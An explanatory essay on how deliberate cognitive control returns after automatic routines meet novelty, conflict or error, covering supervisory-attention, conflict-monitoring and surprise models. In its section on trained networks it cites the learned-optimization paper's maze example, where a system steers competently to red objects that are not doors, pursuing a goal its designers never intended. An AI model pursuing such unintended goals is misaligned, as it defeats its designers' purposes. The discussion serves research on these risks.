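# How deliberate control returns when automatic skills meet novelty, conflict or error, and whether trained AI systems hold a similar reserve

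## Automatic and deliberate control, and the question about AI

People do most well-practiced things, such as reading, typing or driving to work, without attending to each step. When something goes wrong or looks unfamiliar, they can usually go back to thinking through each step. Psychologists study this shift as part of cognitive control, and AI researchers have asked whether trained neural networks have a similar ability in reserve.

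A driver who has used the same road to work for years makes each turn while thinking about the day ahead, and on arrival she could not say which traffic lights were red. One morning a barrier blocks the road. She slows down, stops listening to the radio, pictures the streets on either side and picks one. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same case, a change of route because of roadworks, as a typical example of cognitive control.

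Her usual drive is an automatic process, meaning a well-practiced one that runs quickly once triggered and needs little attention. At the barrier she switches to deliberate control, which is slow, attention-demanding guidance of behavior by a current goal. Most of the literature calls this "cognitive control". In *Cognitive Control*, Badre (2024) qualifies this old distinction by pointing out that automatic behavior is also controlled, in the engineering sense that an input reliably produces the right output. For example, the driver sees the corner and turns the wheel. A soccer goalkeeper has to train this kind of control because the ball would arrive before they finished deliberating. But automatic behavior is inflexible when the goal changes and the scene does not. On Saturday, when the driver means to go to the shops, the corner looks the same, and she may well turn toward the office.

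Automaticity comes in degrees. A common way to measure it is to have people perform the practiced skill while doing a second, demanding task. The less attention the skill takes from the second task, the more automatic it is. The skill takes less attention over training sessions, so *Training Willpower* describes automaticity as a gradual withdrawal of effortful control. This withdrawal may carry risks. *The Real-World Effects of Route Familiarity on Drivers' Eye Fixations* cites data in which drivers had more accidents on familiar roads, but people also drive faster on roads they know, so inattention is probably only part of the reason.

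People who stop controlling a skill deliberately may still be able to do so. In one account Badre describes, people first assemble a task from separate parts (a goal, a rule, a stimulus, a response) that they can reuse elsewhere. With repetition they come to rely on a single representation that binds these parts together. This representation is fast and resists interference but transfers poorly to new situations. Scalp recordings of electrical activity in people doing a rule-based task picked up both kinds of representation at once. On this account the routine could exist alongside the reusable parts without replacing them, though the recordings do not establish that this remains true after years of practice.

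### Two laboratory tasks

Experimenters can't stage an event like a closed road several hundred times in an hour, so they mostly use small tasks in which one response interferes with another. In the Stroop task, whose modern form dates from 1935, people see color words in colored ink and have to name the ink color while ignoring the word. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, the correct answer is "blue", but reading is so practiced that "red" comes to mind anyway. People are slower and make more mistakes on these incongruent items than on congruent ones, where the word and ink color match.

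In the flanker task, which Barbara and Charles Eriksen introduced in 1974, a person responds to a target in the middle of a row, for example by pressing a left or right key to match an arrow's direction. The neighboring arrows point the same way (congruent) or the opposite way (incongruent). Here too, people respond more slowly and less accurately to incongruent rows. Experimenters call the difference in performance between incongruent and congruent rows the congruency effect, and they usually interpret a smaller effect as a sign of stronger control.

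The Stroop task requires people to override reading, a habit they have practiced for thousands of hours. The flanker task requires no such habit, because the interference comes from neighboring items that people fail to ignore. Flanker results are therefore good evidence about how people handle competing responses, but weaker evidence about how they regain control of an automatic skill.

### Novelty, conflict and error

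Three kinds of event seem to bring deliberate control back, and it pays to keep them apart because the evidence for each is different.

A situation is novel when a person has no stored response that fits it. In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, people chose a spoken word in response to each printed noun on a list. After brief practice with the list, the brain circuits they used looked the same as those for repeating the nouns aloud. A new list reversed the change, and regions whose activity had fallen became active again.

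Conflict here means response conflict, the simultaneous activation of two or more incompatible responses. An example is having to name the ink color when the word "red" is printed in blue. The word and the color are both familiar, and the person may still answer correctly, so the difficulty comes only from the competition between the two responses.

An error is a mismatch between what a person intended and what they did, and it does not always bring control back. Badre retells a case from a classic collection of everyday slips, in which someone was about to pour tea into an open tomato can and stopped just in time. Another person in the collection poured juice into a coffee mug, drank all of it, and noticed only because of the thin rim of juice at the bottom. In the laboratory, people often catch their own mistakes. After pressing a wrong key, they tend to respond more slowly and more accurately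 for a moment, even when nobody tells them they were wrong.

The closed road can involve novelty, conflict and error together. The barrier is new, the habit of driving straight on competes with the need to turn, and if the driver has already passed a warning sign, she has made an error. Theories differ in which of these they treat as central. Norman and Shallice proposed a supervisory attentional system that biases the choice among learned routines when automatic selection is not enough, while conflict-monitoring theories start from the competition between responses.

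### Where the brain evidence comes from

Most of the brain research concerns the frontoparietal network, a set of regions that are active across many demanding tasks. They lie in the frontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the parietal cortex, toward the upper back of the brain. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* lists selective attention, working memory, task switching and novel problem-solving among these tasks. Because the range is so broad, many researchers speak of a "multiple-demand" system. The two labels overlap but don't match exactly. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* describes ten core multiple-demand regions in each hemisphere, all inside the frontoparietal network, with weaker shared activity in the regions around them.

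Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, activated this system with a task similar to the driver's. People moved through an on-screen maze with their eyes, choosing at each step between two open locations to reach a remembered goal. In a comparison condition they made similar moves, but only one location was open at each step, so they had nothing to decide. Choosing a route raised activity across the multiple-demand regions and in neighboring regions that deal with visual attention. Mione and colleagues think the system holds a model of the current task, meaning the relevant events and rules and how they fit together. The maze result is also compatible with other proposals about the system's function.

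The anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes and curves around the front of the thick band of fibers that joins the two hemispheres. It responds to errors, conflict and surprise, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many studies in which its upper part became active when a habit clashed with the response a task required. Researchers disagree about what this activity is for, and Vriens and colleagues recall that the region has been called a Rorschach test for neuroscientists. Some theorists think the region tracks whether outcomes match expectations, while others think it calculates how much control is worth exerting.

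The pre-supplementary motor area is also on the inner surface, above the cingulate and just in front of the supplementary motor area. The supplementary motor area connects directly to the primary motor cortex and the spinal cord, whereas the pre-supplementary area has extensive connections with the prefrontal cortex and so links planning with movement. Nachev, Wydell and colleagues (2007), in *The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action*, propose that it settles competition between action plans by strengthening the winner and suppressing the losers. Their patient, whose lesion covered this area on the right side, had trouble replacing a planned left-hand movement with a right-hand one, although her simple reactions were normal. The proposal may be too broad, because Roberts and Husain (2015), in *A dissociation between stopping and switching actions*, tested a patient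 with damage in the same area who handled the flanker task and stopped movements normally but could not switch quickly from one action to another.

Practice usually lowers activity in the frontoparietal and cingulate regions. Patel, Spreng and Turner (2013), in *Functional Brain Changes Following Cognitive and Motor Skills Training*, pooled 38 studies that scanned healthy young adults on the same task before and after training, and found reliable decreases in lateral prefrontal, parietal and dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. Activity rose in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in well-learned movement. The frontoparietal decrease can appear within minutes. Yeon, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Task learning is subserved by a domain-general brain network*, taught 45 people six new tasks in about an hour, and found that the same frontal and parietal regions were more active in the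 first 30 trials of a task variant than in the next 30. The cingulate result is less secure. Only six of the 38 studies contributed to Patel and colleagues' cingulate cluster, and Yeon and colleagues found no cingulate cluster at their main threshold. *Integration and segregation of large-scale brain networks during short-term task automatization* reports that frontoparietal activity fell with practice but activity in a network that includes cingulate regions did not. Frontal activity does not always fall either. *Sustained involvement of a frontal parietal network* (2005) reports that practice left right dorsal prefrontal activity unchanged. Lower activity also does not necessarily mean that a region has become less capable. Yeon and colleagues found that activity in the frontal and parietal regions became more tightly correlated as its overall level dropped.

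### The same question for a trained network

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and repeatedly changes the parameters so that the outputs score better. This is a little like practice, and it can leave the network with something like the driver's routine, in the form of stored associations that give a good answer to a familiar input.

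An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent or very rare in the training data. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an imaginary example. A system learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red, then faces a maze with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It may perform badly there if it relies only on stored associations.

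A trained AI system might handle novelty better if training had produced a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, which is a network that itself searches among options by some internal criterion. Hubinger and colleagues explain the idea with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well because its designer searched for a good design, though the cap itself does no searching. Training likewise searches through possible parameter settings, and the resulting network may do no more searching than the cap. Good results alone, even on unfamiliar inputs, cannot show whether the network is an optimizer, because that depends on what it computes internally.

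General-purpose search is a more demanding notion, because an optimizer might pursue only one built-in goal. In the definition of johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, such a procedure takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Route-finding shows the idea on a small scale. A program looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle can first work out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and it does this by running the same procedure with a different destination. A memorized list of turns fails as soon as one road on it closes. The route-finding program needs only an updated map. (Outside clear examples like this one the concept gets blurry, and *Searching for Search* warns that researchers do not really know what "search" would look like inside a neural network.)

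The question about AI is whether a trained network that answers familiar inputs from stored responses keeps a general procedure for unfamiliar ones. The comparison with people is imperfect, because the driver could plan routes before her commute became routine. For her, the only question is whether that ability lasted. A network typically starts from random parameters, so it has to learn any general procedure in the same training that stores the responses. It may never learn one, and researchers disagree about how likely that is.

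### Three questions to ask of every study

For both people and networks, the evidence bears on three separate questions: whether the general capacity survives practice, whether anything reliably triggers it, and whether it helps once triggered.

The driver's case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose she could describe a good detour to any passenger who asked, so the capacity has survived. She may still drive past the "road closed ahead" sign while thinking about a meeting, in which case nothing triggers deliberate control when it would have been useful. Or she may see the sign, think hard, and choose a side street that ends at a railway line. Control then returned promptly but did not help her. A colleague who has followed spoken directions for years might notice the same sign at once and try to work out a detour, but have no idea where to turn because little of his ability to plan a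 route remains.

Testing practiced people on something new to them can show whether they still have the capacity for deliberate control. A burst of frontoparietal activity or a slower response after a mistake suggests that something triggered control, but people can slow down without performing better. To show that control helped, an experiment has to compare performance with and without it, or at least find that accuracy improved along with the slowing.

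The maze example shows a further complication with "help" in a network. Suppose the system trained on red doors enters the new maze and steers efficiently around every wall to a red object that is not a door. Its ability to find a route has carried over to an unfamiliar maze and been used there, but for a goal its designers never intended.

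## Models of a supervisor above learned routines

When the driver reaches the barrier, her routine for the commute has no next step. Donald Norman and Tim Shallice gave an influential account of such moments in *Attention to Action* (1980). In their model, learned routines compete for control of behavior, and a supervisory attentional system can bias the outcome. They stated the model only in words and published it again as a book chapter in 1986.

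### How routines compete

A schema is a stored routine for a familiar action or thought. Large schemas contain smaller ones. Once the schema for driving is running, it readies schemas for steering, braking and turning, and these in turn ready smaller ones, such as changing gear. Each readied schema has an activation value, which measures how close it is to taking control. The larger schema supplies some of this activation. Most of the rest comes from triggers, the conditions under which the schema is appropriate. The better the scene matches them, the more activation the schema gains. When the value passes a threshold, the schema starts and runs until it reaches its goal or something stops it. Norman and Shallice suggest that the threshold may fall with use, so that a practiced schema would need less activation to start.

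Schemas that need the same hand or the same mental resources inhibit one another's activation, so a small lead grows and usually only one schema passes its threshold. Norman and Shallice call this contention scheduling. Compatible schemas can still overlap. A skilled typist writing "very" can move one finger toward the "e" while another is still reaching for the "v", but the "r" has to wait because it needs the same finger as the "v".

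The supervisory attentional system sits above this competition. It monitors ongoing activity and can raise or lower a schema's activation, but it can't start a schema directly or move a hand. When it stops adding activation, the schema's activation returns to normal. A strong enough trigger can therefore override it, which is how Norman and Shallice explain the intrusion of irrelevant words in the Stroop task. A short lapse of attention can have the same result. One of the two men had decided against another bite of a rich dessert, stopped concentrating for a moment, and ate it.

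Norman and Shallice list five kinds of situation that seem to need the supervisor:

- planning or making a decision
- troubleshooting, when an action already under way goes unexpectedly wrong
- carrying out a sequence that is new or poorly learned
- doing something that the person judges dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

This account includes danger as well as novelty, conflict and error. A driver on an icy road may start attending to every movement of the wheel, even though the road is familiar and nothing has gone wrong yet.

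Everyday slips fit the model fairly well. The psychologist James Reason collected the case of a man who went to get his car and stopped on the way to put on his gardening boots and jacket, as if to work in the garden. According to the model, the sight of the boots triggered a well-practiced schema while the supervisor was not intervening. Reason also had 35 people keep diaries of their slips. They reported a little under one a day each and typically rated themselves as very distracted at the time. These are self-reports, so they leave out any slips people didn't notice.

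Norman and Shallice expect deliberate control to produce better choices in general, but more slowly and one at a time. It also disrupts skilled actions by overriding the fine guidance they get from their triggers. Each small schema must then wait for its own boost in activation, so a fluent movement becomes slow and jerky.

### Coffee without sugar

Suppose a man makes instant coffee the same way every morning, with sugar from a bowl next to the kettle, and today the bowl is gone.

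Once his coffee-making schema starts, it readies the schemas for adding coffee, sugar and milk. The coffee jar in front of him matches the triggers for adding coffee, so that schema passes its threshold and inhibits its rivals. He spoons in the coffee while listening to the news, and so far contention scheduling alone has controlled the task.

The coffee-making schema partly activates the schema for adding sugar, but the sight of the bowl, which normally supplies the rest of the activation, is missing. If there is a box of sugar cubes on the counter and he has a schema for using them, that schema can win and he will hardly notice the difference. Contention scheduling can manage this change because the alternative is already stored. If there are no cubes, the schema for adding milk may win because the carton is in view, and he ends up with unsweetened coffee. Or a bowl of salt may look enough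 like the sugar bowl to trigger the usual movements.

The routine can't represent that the sugar is missing and might be somewhere else. Norman and Shallice point out that a single schema can cover only so many situations, and that contention scheduling can choose between schemas but can't combine information from several of them. The supervisor, which can combine it, detects that the coffee won't be sweet, inhibits the schemas for adding milk and drinking, and activates one for searching the cupboard, which nothing on the counter would have triggered. The man then opens the cupboard using an ordinary, practiced schema for opening doors. If the cupboard has no sugar either, the supervisor can start to build a new schema, such as spooning honey into coffee, from parts of old ones.

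### A computer model of the routine level

Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, turned the lower level of the model into a computer program, because steps that would not work can go unnoticed in a theory stated only in words. They had the program make coffee from a simulated hospital breakfast tray with 13 objects on it.

The program has 22 schemas, linked through goals. Adding sugar from a bowl, for example, has the subgoals of holding a utensil, filling it, emptying it into the mug and putting it down. Each goal is linked to the schemas that could achieve it. Two schemas compete if they serve the same goal or share a subgoal. A second network represents the objects and gives each a separate activation value as an implement, a source and a target, so the mug can be the most active target while the sugar bowl is the most active source.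 A third, very small network represents the two hands. Schemas and objects activate each other, so seeing the sugar bowl makes adding sugar more likely, and preparing to add sugar makes the bowl more likely to be used.

On every cycle the program calculates a net input for each schema. This is a weighted sum of the influence from above (a larger schema or the supervisor), the influence of the objects in view, the schema's excitation of itself, and the inhibition from its competitors, plus a little random noise. The new activation is

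$$A_{t+1} = \sigma\big(P\,\sigma^{-1}(A_t) + I_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the current activation, $I_t$ is the net input and $P$ is persistence, set at 0.8. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps activation between 0 and 1, and gives a resting value of 0.1 when there has been no input. In effect, a schema keeps four-fifths of its accumulated input on each cycle and adds the new input to it. A weak but steady influence can therefore build up to five times its size on a single cycle, and it fades within a few cycles of stopping. A schema starts when its activation passes 0.6. Once it has achieved all its subgoals, its self-excitation turns into self-inhibition, which lets a competitor take over.

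With suitable settings, the program makes coffee without mistakes. In a typical run it took 12 actions over 397 cycles, adding coffee from a packet, then sugar from the bowl with a spoon, then milk. It picked up the milk carton with its right hand because the carton was on the right side of the tray. Because of the random noise, on some runs it added the milk before the sugar or used a sugar packet instead of the bowl.

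Other settings produced familiar slips. The program drank from the sugar bowl, opened the milk and put it down without pouring any, emptied the same sugar packet twice, and poured cereal into the coffee. To imitate brain damage, Cooper and Shallice weakened the influence from above relative to the influence of objects, and ran the program 50 times at each of 101 settings. The program made no errors when the influence from above made up about 75% to 95% of the total. Between 60% and 75%, it left out some steps and repeated others. Below 35%, it did little except pick things up and put them down.

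They compared these results with HH, a patient with frontal damage whom Myrna Schwartz and colleagues had filmed at breakfast. HH put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times. Like the damaged program, he performed many actions that served no current purpose, and his performance varied greatly between occasions. But he often used the wrong object, an error that the scoring almost never found in the program. The program also never went back to repeat a subtask after doing something else, as some patients do. Even the similarities depend partly on the scoring method. With the influence from above at 65% to 75%, one published method rated the program's behavior as normal, while a version of another found a missing subtask and several errors of sequence.

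When Cooper and Shallice damaged the program in a different way, by reducing the schemas' self-excitation, the average delay before the first action rose from 113 cycles to 1,439, while the time for the rest of the task rose only from 390 to 445. People with Parkinson's disease can similarly have great difficulty starting an action but less difficulty continuing it. The program's delay disappeared when it had to add the coffee first, because fewer schemas were competing at the start. This gives a testable prediction that patients should start more easily when the order of a task is fixed.

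The program models routines, but its supervisor is only a fixed input, equal to 1 for any schema whose goal it triggers. Cooper and Shallice leave error detection and correction to a fuller supervisor that they did not build. Objects also never enter or leave the simulated scene, so the program could not fetch more sugar from a cupboard. Its successes support the account of how routines run and break down, but are not evidence about how deliberate control returns.

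### A routine without schemas

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, questioned whether routines need schemas. They objected that Cooper and Shallice had built the hierarchy by hand and had not explained how anyone could learn it. They also described a waiter with three regular customers, who take zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar in their coffee, respectively. A single sugar schema can't vary the amount to suit the customer. Separate schemas for each customer could, but they wouldn't reflect how similar the routines are.

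Botvinick and Plaut's alternative is a recurrent neural network, in which activity at one step feeds back into the network at the next. The input describes the object the network is looking at and the object it is holding. The output is a single action, such as pouring or looking at the spoon. Fifty units between the input and output carry information about earlier steps through the feedback connections. A simulated workspace changes after each action and supplies the next input. The model has no supervisor and no unit that stands for "add sugar".

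The network learned from four versions of a coffee routine, two of a tea routine, and 267 single-step examples of actions that were possible in a given situation. It went through this training set 20,000 times. In each of 300 test runs, it performed one of the trained sequences without error. Its internal activity while adding sugar was similar for coffee and tea, with a slight difference that preserved information about which drink it was making. After retraining on the waiter's task, the same network served all three customers correctly.

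The similarity between these internal states is also a weakness, because a small disturbance can turn one into another. When Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the feedback, the network made errors like everyday slips and like those patients make. This explanation is simpler than Cooper and Shallice's, which needed a different adjustment for each of several kinds of error. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) use it to explain why slips tend to occur at decision points, where the same actions could lead into more than one routine.

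Two programs that work very differently can thus both make coffee without mistakes. Unlike a verbal theory, a simulation can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a behavior, but it can't show that the brain uses that mechanism. Choosing between these two programs requires cases where they make different predictions.

Goals may be such a case. Botvinick and Plaut argued that, at least in routine behavior, schemas and goals are by-products with no causal role. In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) compared the two models in further simulations and concluded that behavior does depend on explicit schemas and goals. Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of their program for fundamental features of their theory.

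Later work gives Cooper and Shallice some support on goals. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine procedure to changed circumstances, and in which their choice of action depended on more than which steps usually occur together. These results are hard to explain with a network that has learned only from sequences of steps, but they may not rule out networks in general. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* agrees that the 2004 network can't account for goal-directed behavior, finds its training implausible, and proposes a network that learns from reward to fix both problems. The review *Order and disorder in everyday action* lists as an open question whether people have several control systems, each able to guide action in different situations.

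In Norman and Shallice's model, a general capacity for deliberate control survives practice because the supervisor is separate from the schemas, and practice only reduces the need for it. The model assumes this separation, and experiments have to test it. Botvinick and Plaut's network has no such reserve. With the sugar bowl missing, it could only produce whatever action its existing connections favored. But they built the network to explain routine behavior, so its success isn't evidence that people lack a supervisor.

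### The homunculus objection

The supervisor can detect that a plan is failing, consider what the person wants, choose a remedy and invent a new routine. Critics of such theories object that a system with all these abilities is a homunculus, a little person inside the head whose intelligence also needs explaining.

Norman and Shallice knew that the psychologist Alan Allport had made a related criticism, that theories of attention relied on a general-purpose central processor. They agreed with much of this, but replied that in their model most practiced action never goes through such a processor and the supervisor only adjusts activation. This gives the homunculus less to do but still leaves it the hard part. They say that some mechanism must have information about the person's various needs and be able to start constructing new schemas, but they don't explain how it would work. Their list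 of situations has the same gap, since something must judge a situation dangerous before the supervisor can respond to it.

Theorists usually try to explain the supervisor by dividing it into operations simple enough to explain one by one. In 1996 Shallice and Paul Burgess proposed separate processes for devising a strategy, putting a temporary new schema into effect, and checking whether it works. This helps only if each part requires less intelligence than the whole. Adding activation to a chosen schema qualifies, because Cooper and Shallice could program it as a single number. Devising a strategy, however, is nearly as hard to explain as the original supervisor. Deciding when to intervene looks more manageable, and conflict-monitoring theories are attempts to reduce it to a calculation of response conflict.

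## Models of the signal that calls for control

Norman and Shallice's model doesn't explain how the supervisor detects that it is needed. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, pointed out that most theories of control had the same gap. They described what control does once it starts, but left it as a homunculus that "just knows" when to start. Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the brain could use a much simpler signal, the amount of conflict between responses. Other theorists have since proposed surprise, expected benefit or uncertainty. Most of these proposals include a formula, so we can work out which events each would miss.

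### Measuring conflict

Botvinick and colleagues added a conflict monitor to existing neural-network models of the Stroop task, the flanker task and a simple choice task. In these networks each possible response has its own unit, whose activation represents how close the network is to giving that response. The units inhibit one another, because a person can give only one answer at a time. Botvinick and colleagues measured the conflict between them with a quantity called energy, which John Hopfield had defined for neural networks in 1982:

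$$E = -\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j w_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of two response units, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between them. Inhibitory weights are negative, so the minus sign makes the energy positive. If only one unit is active, every product is zero and so is the energy. Energy grows when more responses become active or when their activations increase. For two responses with a given total activation, energy is highest when the two are equally active.

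A second formula turns the conflict on one trial into the control setting for the next:

$$C_{t+1} = \lambda C_t + (1-\lambda)(\alpha E_t + \beta)$$

$C_t$ is the strength of control on trial $t$ and $E_t$ is the conflict on that trial. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ convert conflict to the scale of the control setting. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old setting carries over.

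The effect of control depends on the task. A higher $C$ focuses attention on the middle of the row in the flanker model and strengthens color naming in the Stroop model. In the choice task, high conflict lowers a signal that keeps both responses close to their threshold, so the next answer is slower but more likely to be right.

### Two trials with numbers

Suppose a person doing the flanker task can respond left or right. To keep the arithmetic short, set the weight between the two responses to −1, count the pair once, and take the activations at a single moment, although the original flanker model adds up the energy over the whole trial. Let control start at 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, with $\alpha = 10$, $\beta = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Botvinick and colleagues used for this task.

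On a trial where all the arrows point left, the left response reaches an activation of 0.9 and the right response only 0.1, so the energy is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Control for the next trial is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (10 × 0.09) = 1.45, which is lower than before.

If the neighboring arrows instead point the other way, and the two responses reach 0.6 and 0.5, the energy is 0.30. Control then rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (10 × 0.30) = 2.5.

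The flanker model has 3 units of attention and splits whatever the middle does not receive between the two sides. After the easy trial, the middle gets 1.45 and each side 0.775. After the close contest, the middle gets 2.5 and each side only 0.25, so misleading neighbors would interfere less on the next trial. The effect soon fades, since one easy trial would bring control back down from 2.5 to 1.7. For the Stroop task, Botvinick and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.95. With that value, the same close contest would raise control only from 2 to 2.05, so it would take a long run of conflict to make much difference.

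The formula also explains how control might fade with practice. As one response comes to dominate, conflict falls and $C$ gradually decreases without any further decision.

With this loop, the three models reproduced several patterns in human behavior, including slower and more accurate responses after errors. But each model needed its own constants, and the modelers chose in advance what control would act on. Botvinick and colleagues acknowledge that in these simulations conflict changes the strength of control but not its direction. Conflict might therefore signal to the man with no sugar that something is wrong, but not that he should look in the cupboard.

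### Novelty and error as kinds of conflict

Botvinick and colleagues think many unfamiliar situations produce conflict because they suggest several responses at once. They tested the idea on a model of word reading. When they gave it only the letters FI and two blanks, the units for "fish", "find", "fine" and "fire" all became active, and energy, the measure of conflict, was much higher and lasted much longer than when the model received a whole word. But a situation so strange that it suggested no response would have an energy of zero.

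Errors produce conflict because, in a fast task, people often press the wrong key before they have finished processing the stimulus. Processing continues, and the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still under way.

Engineers had already used similar signals. Soar, a problem-solving program from 1987, began a search when it reached an impasse, such as when it had selected two incompatible rules. In 1992 Dean Pomerleau described a neural network that steered a vehicle using a camera. On an ordinary road, activity across its output units formed a single smooth hump. At a fork, each branch activated its own steering direction, so the output no longer matched that shape. The system measured this mismatch and used it as a sign that it needed outside guidance.

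### The confident wrong habit

When the driver who means to go to the shops on Saturday reaches the corner, the turn toward the office is strongly active, and nothing in view suggests the other direction. Suppose the wrong turn has an activation of 0.95 and the correct one 0.02. The energy is then 0.019, about a fifth of its value in the easy flanker trial. With the same constants as before, the formula lowers control from 2 to about 1.1 just as she makes the wrong turn.

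This happens because the energy formula has no term for whether a response is correct. It measures competition between responses, and a strong habit produces very little. Conflict can appear only if something other than the habit has already activated the right response. In the Stroop task, the experimenter's instruction does this. For the driver, only her own intention can do it, and it may not if she is thinking about something else at the corner.

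The Stroop model has the same limit. Botvinick and colleagues found that weakening the color-naming unit increased conflict, as it should if conflict signals insufficient control. But conflict would probably fall again if color naming had very little support, because word reading would then face almost no competition.

Errors also produce less conflict when the competition has had time to settle. Botvinick and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to wait two seconds before answering. Their errors did not produce the error-related negativity, a negative voltage that appears over the front of the scalp within about a tenth of a second of a mistaken response.

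Botvinick and colleagues suggested that pain and explicit feedback, as well as conflict, can signal a need for control. They valued conflict because it can provide a warning before anything has gone wrong. But a habit that faces no competition produces no conflict, so there is no such warning about it.

### Control that attaches to particular items

In the 2001 Stroop model, conflict on one item strengthens color naming for every item. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) argued in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* that this is too general. They started from a finding by Larry Jacoby and colleagues, who used a Stroop list that was half congruent overall, but in which some words usually appeared in the matching color and others usually in a different one. People showed a larger Stroop effect for the words that usually matched. A single control setting for the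 whole task can't explain this, because the two kinds of word were mixed and people could not know which was coming next.

Blais and colleagues built two versions of the model and ran each on 1,000 random lists. In the first, as in the 2001 model, conflict changed the strength of color naming as a whole. Its Stroop effect was practically the same for mostly congruent items (164.2 processing cycles) and mostly incongruent ones (163.5). In the second, conflict changed only the connection for the color that had just appeared. The Stroop effect was then larger for mostly congruent items (191.5 cycles) than for mostly incongruent ones (161.3), as it is in people.

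The second version also explained why the Stroop effect grows when most of a list is congruent, a result that had seemed to require a general control setting. It produced a change of 43.1 cycles, against 42.0 for the first version. However, with only item-level control, it did not reproduce the drop in interference that people show just after an incongruent trial. This drop seems to persist, though it is smaller, when the item does not repeat. Blais and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid with both kinds of control, which reproduced all three results in preliminary simulations.

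Simple learning might explain part of the item effect, since people respond faster to pairings they have seen more often. Blais and colleagues cite evidence against this explanation from Jacoby's group, who found that the manipulation changed the influence of the word but not color processing. That finding is also hard to reconcile with Blais and colleagues' own model, which adjusts color processing.

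A general control setting that rises after one difficult item can help with an item the person has never seen, but an adjustment tied to the word "red" printed in blue ink can't, and is closer to another learned association than to a general reserve.

### Surprise

A prediction error is the difference between what happens and what a person expected. In 2002 Clay Holroyd and Michael Coles proposed that the brain's response to a mistake reflects a negative prediction error, meaning that events have turned out worse than expected. As Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, summarize the theory, this signal drives learning that improves later choices of action. The usual formula for such an error is

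$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received, $V(s_t)$ is the value expected from the situation before the action, $V(s_{t+1})$ is the value expected from the situation after it, and $\gamma$ is a discount on future reward. The learner then adds a fraction of $\delta_t$ to the old value.

Suppose the driver's usual turn has a stored value of 0.9, and one morning it leads to a dead end worth nothing. The prediction error is −0.9. A confident habit that caused almost no conflict beforehand can therefore produce a large signal when it fails. But the signal comes only after the failure, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the stored value falls only to 0.72, so the driver may still favor the turn the next day.

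William Alexander and Joshua Brown's predicted response-outcome model of 2011 uses a different kind of surprise. Brown and Alexander (2017), in *Foraging Value, Risk Avoidance, and Multiple Control Signals*, describe how it works. The model learns to predict pairs of a response and an outcome, such as "press left" and "correct". Leaving out some of its terms, the prediction $P$ for a pair changes by

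$$P_{t+1} = P_t + A\,(O_t - P_t)$$

where $O_t$ is 1 if the pair occurred and 0 if it did not, and $A$ is the learning rate. Positive surprise is the amount by which $O$ exceeds $P$, when something unexpected occurs. Negative surprise is the amount by which $P$ exceeds $O$, when something expected fails to occur. "Negative" here refers to the absence of an event, which may be good or bad.

Alexander and Brown's model and Holroyd and Coles's theory make different predictions when someone doing a very hard task expects to fail with a probability of 0.8 but succeeds. In Holroyd and Coles's theory, there is no negative prediction error, because the outcome is better than expected. In Alexander and Brown's model, negative surprise is 0.8, because the expected failure did not occur.

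The model also reproduces cingulate responses to conflict, using its predictions of outcomes instead of a direct measure of competition. However, the original version explained the signal better than the signal's effect on behavior. Brown and Alexander note that negative surprise in that version affected behavior only slightly and indirectly, through the learning rate.

Neither kind of surprise helps the driver who turns toward the office on Saturday, because the street and then the office parking lot look exactly as her routine leads her to expect. She can be surprised only once she compares where she is with where she meant to go.

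### The expected value of control

Conflict and surprise can show that something needs attention, but they do not show whether attention is worth the effort. Shenhav and colleagues propose that the brain compares possible control signals and chooses the one with the highest expected value. A control signal has an identity, such as "name the color", and an intensity. Its value is

$$\text{EVC}(\text{signal}, \text{state}) = \sum_i \Pr(\text{outcome}_i \mid \text{signal}, \text{state})\,\text{Value}(\text{outcome}_i) - \text{Cost}(\text{signal})$$

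The state includes the surroundings and the person's own condition. The value of an outcome includes its immediate reward and a discounted estimate of what the person could achieve afterward. The cost rises with the intensity of control, because people find mental effort unpleasant and will sometimes give up a reward to avoid it.

For example, suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and an error earns nothing. Weak control gives a 60% chance of success but deducts 1 point, moderate control gives 85% but deducts 2, and strong control gives 98% but deducts 4. The expected values are 5, 6.5 and 5.8, so moderate control is best. If the reward doubles to 20 points, the values become 11, 15 and 15.6, and strong control is slightly better.

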